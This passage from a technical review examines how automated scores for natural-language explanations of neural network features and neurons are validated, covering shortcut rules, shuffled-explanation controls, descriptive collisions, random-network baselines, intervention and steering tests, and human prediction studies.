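The extra-label check uses random labels, but the errors in real explanations are systematic. If a feature responds to only some occurrences of "stop", the explanation "the word 'stop'" wrongly covers all the others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the check with real broader categories in place of random labels, and the results were almost identical.

A metric that fails a check can still be useful. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues scored neurons with known concepts against both the correct concept and incorrect ones, then measured how well each metric ranked the correct concepts higher (1 is perfect and guessing is near 0). Pearson correlation did best, at 0.877. Balanced accuracy scored 0.798, nearly as high as F1 at 0.814, even though it had failed the extra-label check. Recall scored 0.672, and correlation on top and random inputs scored 0.661.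 Balanced accuracy evidently works for separating "lizard" from "coffee mug", but it works poorly for separating "lizard" from "reptile" when both are rare.

### Rules that ignore the explanation

These checks take the labels as given. In practice, a language model has to apply the explanation, and the test items may contain other clues to the right answer. In the preprint that compared simulation scores on two sets of texts, Chen looked for such clues by writing explanation-free rules, which answer the test items using only information about how the items were built.

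The clearest example comes from fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, each with twenty activating and five non-activating excerpts. The activating excerpts are usually 17 tokens long, with the feature's strongest activation on the ninth (centre) token, so that token nearly always has a mark. In the non-activating excerpts, a program places the marks at fixed "random" positions, which almost never include the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark is therefore nearly always right.

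The number of marks is also a clue. The software marks only the stronger activations in activating excerpts, but it also counts weak activations when deciding how many tokens to mark in non-activating excerpts. As a result, non-activating excerpts for GPT-2 small have 3.6 marks on average, while activating ones have 1.9.

| Test items | What the rule uses | Rule | Language-model scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
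| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 small features | Whether the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 small features | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 12 Gemma 2 2B features | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Whether a text is among the first five | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and the simulation scores are correlations. The last row uses OpenAI's published data, which lists each neuron's five most activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts beats GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so the result is about the data, not how GPT-4 made its predictions.

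Chen also derives a limit on what the marks alone can reveal. For any rule based only on the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + d)

where d is the largest possible difference between the share of activating items that meet some condition on the marks and the share of non-activating items that meet it. If 96% of the activating items and none of the others have a mark on the centre token, a rule can score 0.98. If the marks in both groups follow the same distribution, d is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. One could achieve this by copying the mark positions for each non-activating excerpt from a random activating one. Chen proposes this remedy but did not build or test such items.

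The result for the centre token is less certain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software and had to infer which version the site used. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts had been spread uniformly at random, the centre-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language-model scorers on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions in those excerpts, so it is safer evidence that the items contain a clue.

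The language models showed little sign of using the centre-token clue. A scorer that fully exploited it would have reached about 0.98, not 0.838. Chen also looked at the items on which the clue gives the wrong answer, only 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating items with no mark on the centre token, and rejected all 5 non-activating items that had one. These items are too few to rule out some influence. It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks, because their accuracy was somewhat higher on features for which a rule based on that number worked well (a rank correlation of about 0.3).

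The rules make 0.838 hard to interpret, since a high score on these items doesn't require any knowledge of the explanation, but they don't prove that the published scores are wrong. In EleutherAI's current software, 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature were also shown to the explainer, which could also raise scores.

### Shuffled explanations

A more direct control keeps the test items and the scorer but replaces each feature's explanation with another feature's. If the score barely changes, it wasn't measuring the explanation.

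For this test, Chen removed the position clue by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random place. Each of 49 GPT-2 small features had about five activating windows and five random ones. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The table shows the simulation scores.

| Scorer | Test items | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
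|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Natural windows, 49 features | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural windows, 49 features | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev | OpenAI's data, 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |

Nearly all of Jev's score depends on having the right explanation. On the natural windows, the best rule that predicts activity at the same position for every feature scored only 0.015. An open model, Llama, also passed the test, which matters because Jev's developer doesn't disclose the model's architecture or training data. The evidence for Llama is weaker because its score was not clearly better than the 0.171 scored by a rule that uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature.

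The control can also reveal a bad scorer. Two small open models of the same general type as Jev scored 0.012 and 0.000 on the 400 neurons, and neither scored significantly higher with the real explanations than with shuffled ones.

A simulation score can still be high for a partly uninteresting reason, such as the scorer recognising which texts activate the feature without finding the right tokens in them. Chen separates the two contributions:

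r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. On the natural windows, the first term contributes 0.285 of Jev's score and the second 0.045, so most of the score came from finding the right tokens within each text. On OpenAI's data, Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037, and 0.027 of that came from the second term, so most of its advantage there was in telling texts apart.

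Chen also trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's excerpts, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. A second copy, trained without explanations, reached 0.438, or 83% of that. On the natural windows, the correlation for the scorer trained with explanations fell to 0.193. Most of the apparent skill may therefore come from how the excerpts were cut, so anyone who trains a scorer on such excerpts should also train one without explanations.

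A shuffled explanation is usually about a completely different subject, so this test is easy to pass. For the example feature, "the word 'stop'" omits the negated auxiliary but would still score far higher than "legal clauses". Testing whether a score depends on such details requires a substitute explanation from a similar feature.

### Features that share an explanation

Sometimes a similar feature has exactly the same explanation. McCann calls this descriptive collision. In the set of 722 expert-labelled features, 82.1% share their label with at least one other. McCann measures how much uncertainty remains about which feature a label refers to as

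H = Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

where N is the number of features and n_a is the number with label a. The result is 2.85 bits, compared with 9.50 bits before reading the label. That is like having to choose between about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 bits. These figures may be slightly off, because the counts McCann gives for the two models, 470 and 277, don't add up to 722 even after removing the one duplicate mentioned.

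McCann argues that detection scores can't reveal a collision. If two features fire on the same test texts and have the same explanation, they get the same score, so swapping them changes nothing. This is true but covers only an extreme case, since no description of inputs could separate two features that fire on the same texts.

Features that overlap only partly, or not at all, are more interesting. Suppose feature A is the example feature, which fires on "stop" after a negated auxiliary, and feature B fires on "stop" in "bus stop" and "stop sign". Both have the explanation "the word 'stop'". With random non-activating texts, the explanation gets a perfect detection score for both features. Swapping A and B would change neither score, even though the features never fire on the same token.

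McCann proposes a discrimination score to catch this. For a feature f with explanation e, take the k features g whose activations are most similar to those of f, and compute

S = (1/k) Σ_g P( J(t⁺, e) > J(t⁻, e) )

J(t, e) is the probability that a language-model judge gives for the feature firing on text t after reading explanation e. The text t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f. The exact explanation of feature A leads the judge to rate "don't stop" above "the bus stop is closed", so its score against feature B is 1. The explanation "the word 'stop'" fits both texts equally well, and McCann expects it to score about 0.5. As written, though, the formula would produce a score of 0 if the judge gave both texts the same probability, such as 0.95, so ties should count as half.

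The formula also can't be applied when f and g fire on the same texts, the case in McCann's own proof, because there is no t⁺ or t⁻ to compare. In other cases, the score works much like a detection test with close negatives taken from neighbouring features. It avoids the flaw in EleutherAI's version of that test, because t⁻ never activates the original feature. With 8 neighbours and 4 pairs of texts for each, the judge assesses 64 texts per feature, fewer than the 200 in Paulo and colleagues' detection test. McCann didn't compute any discrimination scores, so we don't know how many real explanations would fail.

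McCann's alternative, which requires less compute, is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This penalty seems too harsh because, as McCann acknowledges, several layers of a network may each have a feature that really responds to plural nouns. It is also easy to avoid, since changing the label to "nouns in the plural" removes it without adding information.

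### Random networks and random SAEs

Researchers sometimes treat high explanation scores as evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, while others had random embeddings too. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a token occurred, so that no feature could respond consistently to a word.

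For the largest model, fuzzing scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively badly in smaller models, such as the one with 70 million parameters. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. The overlap therefore depends on model size.

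The explanations and their scores could still be correct. A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activity, so an SAE can find a latent that fires only on "stop". "The word 'stop'" is then a correct explanation and deserves a high score. The experiment shows that a feature can have an accurate explanation without reflecting anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the networks. They calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

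H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract patterns. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, however, and the negative control had high entropy because its latents fired on tokens with no pattern at all.

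The negative control also gives indirect evidence that the scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, was not relying on clues like those Chen found. Heap and colleagues based their tests on EleutherAI's software, and Chen later found such clues in that software's marks. If the items in this experiment had them, a scorer that relied on them should have done well on the negative control too, but Llama 3.1 70B scored near chance.

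Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder (the matrix E) determines when each latent fires, and its decoder (D) holds the latents' directions. In one version, they froze the encoder at random values and trained only the decoder and the activation thresholds. In the "soft-frozen" decoder version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

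Korznikov and colleagues tested 200 latents per SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They used GPT-4o-mini to write and score the explanations, with 50 activating and 50 random texts per latent. Average detection accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder (the paper gives both figures). They conclude that a high score does not establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

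That conclusion is reasonable, but the way detection works helps explain the close match. Detection depends only on when a latent fires, which the soft-frozen version could still learn because its encoder trained freely. The test never uses the decoder directions, which were close to random in that version. An accurate explanation of when a latent fires is therefore no evidence that its decoder direction is meaningful.

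The frozen encoder is the better control for explanations, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Detection scores therefore do drop when the activation patterns are random, although many random patterns were still fairly easy to describe.

The evidence for a "match" is also limited because Korznikov and colleagues ran the interpretability test only once per SAE. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 could be noise, but the true gap could also be larger. They repeated their other tests with three random seeds. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, in 21 of 30 on finding a concept with a single latent, and in 20 of 30 on editing facts.

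Another objection is that SAE latents may be meaningful only in groups. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and use latents one at a time, so group meaning wouldn't justify the labels. They also tested the five most useful latents for each concept together, and the fully trained SAEs outperformed the best random versions by only 3.0% to 7.9%. This answers the objection only in part, because five latents is a small group. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and Heap and colleagues express a similar reservation about theirs.

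### Controls for similarity to a reference

BERTScore, sentence-embedding similarity and LLM judges need the same kind of control. An explanation can resemble its reference because it describes the right feature, but also because all explanations are short English phrases with similar wording. Three substitutes for the explanation help to separate these causes:

- **A shuffled explanation**, taken from a random other feature. Its average score is what an explanation gets for sounding like an explanation.
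- **A constant label**, the same for every feature. The best constant is the generic phrase with the highest average score. Researchers should choose it on one set of features and test it on another, so that it doesn't benefit from hindsight.
- **The explanation of a similar feature**, such as the one with the closest direction or the most similar activations. It usually has the right subject and the wrong details.

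The invented BERTScores below show how the three could change how we interpret a result. The last column rescales the scores so that shuffled explanations get 0 and a perfect match gets 1.

| Text compared with the reference | Raw BERTScore | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's own explanation | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| A similar feature's explanation | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Best constant label | 0.87 | 0.13 |
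| Shuffled explanation | 0.85 | 0 |

Only 0.07 of the explainer's 0.27 gain over the shuffled control is specific to the feature. A phrase that contains no information about any feature gets half of the 0.27, and the explanation of a similar feature gets about three quarters, so using the shuffled control alone would give the explainer too much credit.

The constant label is an especially important control for similarity scores. When Bai and colleagues compared methods by average similarity to human labels, the constant label "depictions" beat every real method. In a detection test it would score only 0.5, because it would lead to the same answer for every text.

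Li and colleagues' nearest-neighbour baseline already serves as a similar-feature control. Their best trained explainer beat it by 17.5 points when scored by the LLM judge, and this margin is more informative than the explainer's score of 76.0.

Collisions, where the substitute label is the same as the original, complicate all of these comparisons. In McCann's set, a label taken from a random other feature would match that of a "plural nouns" feature 14% of the time and get a perfect score. Researchers can leave out such pairs, but they should report how many there were.

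None of these controls can reveal a mistake in the reference, because an explainer that makes the same mistake will beat all three substitutes.

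## Interventions and user tasks: whether scores track usefulness

A useful explanation helps someone predict what changing a feature will do, predict where the feature fires, or complete a task. Detection, fuzzing and simulation test predictions of where a feature fires, but a language model makes the predictions instead of a person. Similarity scores test none of these uses, so we need separate evidence to tell whether the scores are related to usefulness.

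### Why triggers and effects can differ

A feature's triggers and effects depend on different weights in the network. A neuron's incoming weights determine when it fires, and its outgoing weights determine what it contributes to later layers. The encoder and decoder weights of an SAE latent play similar roles. Training tends to relate a feature's triggers to its effects, but one phrase may not describe both.

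*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The feature apparently promotes the concept of war in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars. Someone who had read only "business competition" wouldn't expect this. Similarly, the "stop" feature might make the model more likely to write a verb ending in "-ing", because such verbs often follow "don't stop", but the exact explanation of when it fires doesn't mention this.

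### Swapping activations between prompts

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* was an early test of whether well-scored explanations identify neurons that matter to the model's behaviour. It began with 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, a score that only about 1,700 of 300,000 neurons reached. On new sentences, these explanations predicted activity with an average F1 of 0.56 (precision 0.64, recall 0.50), while explanations of randomly chosen other neurons scored 0.

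The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. This is only weak evidence that simulation is uninformative, because all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would greatly weaken any correlation. The low average F1 is more worrying, since these explanations had the highest simulation scores.

The causal test used interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one run of the model into another:

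1. Choose a task the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
2. Run the model on a source prompt s, such as "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation z.
3. Run it on the base prompt b, "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron's activation to z.
4. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

If M(s) is the ordinary run on s, M_{a←z}(b) is the run on b with neuron a set to z, and τ reads off the answer, the neuron passes when

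τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

The score is the share of prompt pairs that pass. The researchers found no task in which one neuron was enough to change the answer, so they swapped groups of neurons. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they ranked neurons by the simulation scores of explanations that mentioned the concept, then swapped the top K%. For every concept except numbers, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. Ranking neurons by how closely their activity followed the concept's tokens worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% by that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

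Activity patterns therefore contained information about which neurons mattered, but the explanations and their scores lost most of it. The activity ranking had an advantage, though, because the researchers computed it from tokens in the test inputs. A correct explanation could also fail this test. If hundreds of neurons encode the year, swapping a few may change nothing, even if "years" describes each one perfectly. Whatever the reason, someone choosing neurons to edit by their explanations would usually have done no better than guessing.

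### Replacing activations with predicted ones

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* seems to contradict this, because it found that a predictive score tracked a causal one. The causal score, called ablation scoring, replaces a neuron's activations with those predicted from the explanation and measures how well the network's output is preserved. Replacing every activation with the neuron's average gives a score of 0, and perfect predictions can reach 1. In layer 4 of ResNet-50, earlier explanation methods averaged at most 0.02, and the best linear explanations averaged 0.0727. Explanations whose predictions correlated better with the true activations also had higher ablation scores, in a roughly quadratic relationship.

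Simple algebra can explain that shape. If the correlation is r, the best rescaled predictions leave a share 1 − r² of the activation's variance unexplained. If the damage to the output grows with the square of the activation error, the ablation score is about

1 − (1 − r²) = r²

A correlation of 0.3 then gives an ablation score of only 0.09, which would also help explain the low scores. OpenAI had similarly found that most explanations of GPT-2 neurons scored close to 0 when it measured ablation on random texts.

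The two studies are compatible because they test different abilities. Ablation scoring requires only accurate activations, because the network's own outgoing weights produce the effect. An explanation can therefore score well without telling its reader anything about that effect.

### Matching descriptions to steered text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a feature's description matches what the model writes when they change the feature's value, a technique called steering. They gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and held the feature at two positive and two negative values, which produced 12 short texts. They did the same for two other random features, then asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets fitted the description (guessing would be right a third of the time).

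Steering values were chosen to shift the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, so that steering strength was comparable. The shift was measured by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Steering that is too weak would have no visible effect, and steering that is too strong makes the text degenerate.

They also ran an input test, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. A description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. They compared three kinds of description, all written by a language model from different evidence:

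- **Activating texts.** This is the usual method.
- **Vocabulary projection.** The feature's direction v is passed through the model's final normalization and its output matrix W, giving W · LayerNorm(v), which has one number per token in the vocabulary. The describer sees the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers.
- **Token change.** The researchers amplify the feature on 32 random texts and show the describer the tokens whose scores change most.

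The table gives the pass rates that bear most directly on the difference. The two columns come from different models.

| Evidence behind the description | Output test, Gemma 2 2B SAE features | Input test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 49.2% | 85.6% |
| Activating texts, best of several by simulation | – | 89.8% |
| Vocabulary projection | 56.5% | 71.2% |
| Token change | 54.9% | 74.0% |

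Descriptions based on activating texts helped the judge identify features' effects, beating guessing by 16 points on the output test, compared with 23 for vocabulary projection. Across the models and feature types tested, descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on inputs, and the other two kinds did better on outputs, in some cases by 15 to 30 points.

The second row is the most relevant to whether an easily computed score tracks usefulness. Transluce, a research lab, wrote several descriptions per neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. These descriptions had the best result of any method on the input test, but the output-based descriptions beat them on the output test. Selecting by simulation score may well have improved what simulation measures, although Transluce's process also differed from the plain method in other ways. Selection didn't make up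 for the descriptions' lack of information about the neurons' effects on output.

Combining the kinds of evidence worked best overall. For Gemma, the combined descriptions beat the best single kind by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

However, both tests are fairly easy. The unrelated sentences in the input test are not close negatives, so the description "the word 'stop'" would pass if only one of the five sentences written from it contained "don't stop". In the output test, the alternatives come from random features, so a description can pass by getting only the general subject right. The results are good evidence that triggers and effects differ, but not that a passing description is precise.

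Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and tried about 1,600 prompts on each, built from the descriptions and the tokens behind them. The prompts activated 62% of these features in the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) and 9.1% in the MLP layers, which contain the neurons. Of the successes, 73% came from a prompt with only a start-of-text marker and one token, and only 12% came from a sentence written by a language model. Much of the success may have come from trying many tokens rather than from the descriptions.

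### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues introduced a continuous score for the same purpose. For each prompt x, the model writes one text i with the feature changed and one text g without the change. A scorer then estimates how probable the explanation z is after reading each text, and the score is the average increase:

S = E[ log p(z | i) − log p(z | g) ]

If the explanation is "words about reputation" and the changed model keeps writing about honour and prestige, the explanation becomes more probable and S is positive. A strong enough intervention would make the model repeat one word, which is easy to explain, so scores are compared only at a fixed intervention strength, again measured by KL divergence. Explanation length could still matter, since a longer explanation has more tokens whose probability can rise.

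On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the score passed two controls that any such measure should pass. Features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a randomly initialized one, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones.

Paulo and colleagues also report a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, but the two scores belong to different explanations of each feature. They wrote one explanation from the feature's activating texts and scored it with fuzzing, then wrote another from its effects and scored that with the intervention method. The correlation therefore means that features that are hard to describe by their inputs are, on average, slightly easier to describe by their outputs. Testing whether explanations that predict activity well are worse at predicting effects, and whether fuzzing tracks usefulness for steering, would require giving the *same*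 explanation both scores.

### Whether people can predict activity

Fuzzing, simulation and detection scores agree reasonably well with human ratings of explanations. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on at least five texts each, from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The average ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only 0.34 with surprisal scoring and 0.32 with embedding scoring. With only 81 explanations, the differences among the top three could be due to chance. An explanation that is too broad still fits every activating text, so these correlations don't show that the scores detect mistakes in scope.

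Having people make predictions is a better test. In the *SAEExplainer* study, annotators picked the activating text from a pair about 87% of the time. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, ran a similar test with five medical experts. They trained SAEs on the vectors that a medical search system uses to represent questions and passages, so the features respond to whole passages rather than single tokens. The experts read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with one passage, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the passage would activate the feature. Half of the passages strongly activated their feature, and the rest did not activate it.

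The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the true answers and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. All three errors were activating passages that the experts had rejected. With only 30 passages, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

The features also came from the 60 with the highest automated scores. When a language model made the predictions for a much broader set of features, the average correlation was 0.44 on the collection used for training and 0.23 to 0.33 on five others. Those figures aren't directly comparable with 0.81, which pools five people's judgments over easier features. The experiment shows that people can use the best-scoring descriptions, but it doesn't show whether the automated score tracks usefulness. That would require testing people on low-scoring descriptions too. If the experts had done equally well on those, the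 score wouldn't have helped anyone choose between descriptions.

### Scoring features without explanations

Predictive scores depend partly on the feature itself, not only on its explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* measures the feature's part with intruder detection. A person or language model sees five short texts with marked tokens and has to find the only one that doesn't activate the feature. Guessing is right 20% of the time. In each trial, the four activating texts come from the same tenth of the activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

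The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs on a small language model. Their average accuracy was 65%, rising to 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy across these latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, but was lower on most of them.

This is higher than the 0.69 for fuzzing and human ratings, but the researchers point out that people and model did exactly the same task here, unlike in the earlier comparison. Two specialists who know what SAE latents look like may also do this task better than ordinary users. Still, the result shows that people can often recognise a feature's pattern without reading a description.

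A version that uses less compute, by checking whether activating texts have similar sentence embeddings, did much worse. It barely beat guessing in most of the activation range, and its correlation with human accuracy was 0.48. The researchers suspect that a small embedding model captures the general context but mostly doesn't capture which token is active.

### Text compared with images

If people can learn a feature from examples, a written explanation may sometimes be less useful than the examples themselves. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats for SAE features of image models in *From Activation to Intervention*. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of a feature and two new images, and asked which image activated the feature more. The test covered 1,000 features per benchmark, with five image pairs per feature. The images in each pair were similar overall but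 differed strongly in activation, so the less activating image served as a close negative.

The explanation was either a text or a set of images. "Top" images activate the feature strongly and "bottom" images weakly. Gu and colleagues also made intervention images by changing the feature's strength in the model's representation and converting the result back into a picture. The table shows percent accuracy (guessing would score 50%) for features of DINOv3, one of their two image models.

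| Explanation | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text written from top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top, bottom and intervention images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Text was the least accurate format in every column and for the other image model. It nearly matched top images on ImageNet, where the categories are broad, but fell further behind on birds and cars, where features often depend on details that are hard to put into words. Adding bottom images produced the largest gain. The text was written from top images alone, so part of its deficit may come from the lack of bottom images rather than from the use of language.

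The intervention images did better than top and bottom images in seven of eight settings, usually by one or two points. For one feature, the examples suggested pale tail feathers, tail pose or a bird in flight. Amplifying the feature turned the tail white, which confirmed the first explanation. Seeing what a feature does can therefore help predict when it fires. However, the predictor was a language model, so we don't know how much a person would gain. Changing a feature of this type also moved its activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

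### When experts score below the automated methods

In a report on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that explanations interpretability experts had investigated carefully did poorly on predictive scores, which suggests that these scores don't track quality reliably. The experts explained features of Gemma 2 2B using Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and steer the model. The competing explanations came from Delphi (EleutherAI's standard software) and from an AI agent that could run similar experiments.

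The report's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages over three scores. Comparable results for the 27 features are below.

| Score | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
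| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

The experts still come last, but the gap in the average is 14 to 16 points, not 24 to 26.

Parkhamchuk and Payne treat this as weak evidence of a ceiling. In their view, many SAE features have no clean one-sentence explanation, so even a careful expert can't score higher, and the quality of the SAE may limit the scores. The results by feature type offer some support, since the best explanation averaged 91.6% on features that fire mostly on a single token and 76.7% on those that fire on many.

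But a ceiling can't explain why two explanations of the *same* feature score so differently. One expert wrote that a feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The expert's version covers everything in Delphi's and adds two rare phrases, so a scorer that applied it correctly should have done about as well on ordinary texts. The experts also trailed on the easiest group of features, averaging 70.0%.

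Parkhamchuk and Payne also discuss a competing interpretation, that describing what experts notice doesn't raise the scores. Weak activations make up more than 98% of a feature's activity and are much noisier than the top examples. Experts who describe them have to add qualifications, which seem to confuse the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5. The near tie on embedding scores fits this interpretation, since embedding scoring doesn't require a language model to apply the explanation as a rule. But it is only modest support, because embeddings are insensitive to detail anyway.

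Experts also notice a feature's effects on the model's output. One expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Delphi's version may be more useful for predicting the feature's activity, but someone who wants to steer the model may prefer the expert's. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind.

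The agent's behaviour is further evidence that the scores reward the wrong things. It could steer the model but rarely did, because what it learned that way didn't raise its scores. On one feature, it made 45 attempts at rewording an explanation for a gain of 2%. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

I find the rival reading more convincing for the largest gaps, but the experts may also have been wrong about some features. Parkhamchuk and Payne set their own criteria when they judged the experts' explanations better, and the report describes no blind test in which other people used both versions to make predictions. A stronger scorer might also handle qualifications better.

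### Using descriptions to diagnose search errors

Completing a real task is the hardest use of explanations to study, and the evidence is mostly examples. Bouchacourt and Brison used their descriptions to work out why the medical search system ranked passages as it did. For a question about which laboratory tests newborns on oral retinoids need, and how often, the system ranked the passage with the answer 23rd. It ranked a passage about acne patients 4th, although that passage never mentions children or newborns.

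The features that separated the two passages most had the labels "laboratory", "retinoids", "surveillance" and "infant health". The first three favoured the acne passage, which repeats those words. Only "infant health" favoured the correct passage, which gives a testing schedule without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". These short topic names were enough to make the error understandable. An engineer trying to fix the error by changing the "surveillance" feature would need to know much more about that feature's scope and effects. Bouchacourt and Brison chose the example themselves and didn't measure whether users diagnose errors faster or more accurately with the descriptions.

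### Similarity to a reference and usefulness

No published study seems to have directly tested whether feature explanations that score higher on BERTScore, or on any other measure of similarity to a reference, are more useful. Van der Ben and colleagues used BERTScore only to see how much explanations changed between runs.

The closest study to a direct test is *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), which compared several prompts for writing explanations. It scored the explanations by simulation, by sentence-embedding similarity to OpenAI's explanations of the same neurons, and by the researchers' own ratings from 1 to 5. It also used OpenAI's "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known explanation, which avoid relying on an unreliable reference. But the study ranks only a handful of prompts. Even if the measures ranked them the same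 way, that wouldn't show that when two explanations of one neuron are compared, the one more similar to the reference is better. The researchers' ratings also measure how well an explanation fits the displayed activations, not how useful it is.

Indirect evidence suggests that similarity does not always track usefulness. Li and colleagues' explainer predicted activations slightly better than the labels their judge treated as correct, and crowd ratings of image-neuron descriptions ranked the methods in a different order from every similarity measure.

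Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions of each of 100 features, one based on activating texts and one on vocabulary projection. All the descriptions had passed both the input and the output test. The two were similar for 41 features. For the other 59, one was more abstract, or the two described different aspects of the feature. If the activation-based description were the reference, a similarity score would penalize many of the vocabulary-projection descriptions of those 59 features, even though they had passed the same tests.

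Scores can also depend too much on wording. Bouchacourt and Brison described each feature in full sentences and as a list of characteristic words, such as "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised". A language model predicted activity equally well from either, with correlations of 0.440 and 0.439 on the training collection. Nobody computed BERTScores for these descriptions, but the word list would probably score lower against a reference written as a sentence.

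Similarity scores may still track usefulness. Among explanations in the same style, the one closer to a good reference may usually be more useful, and an explanation on the wrong subject will tend to do badly on both similarity and usefulness. Testing this would take little work, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues have released their code and descriptions. A researcher could compute each description's BERTScore against a separate reference and check whether higher scores go with passing the input test, the output test, or neither.
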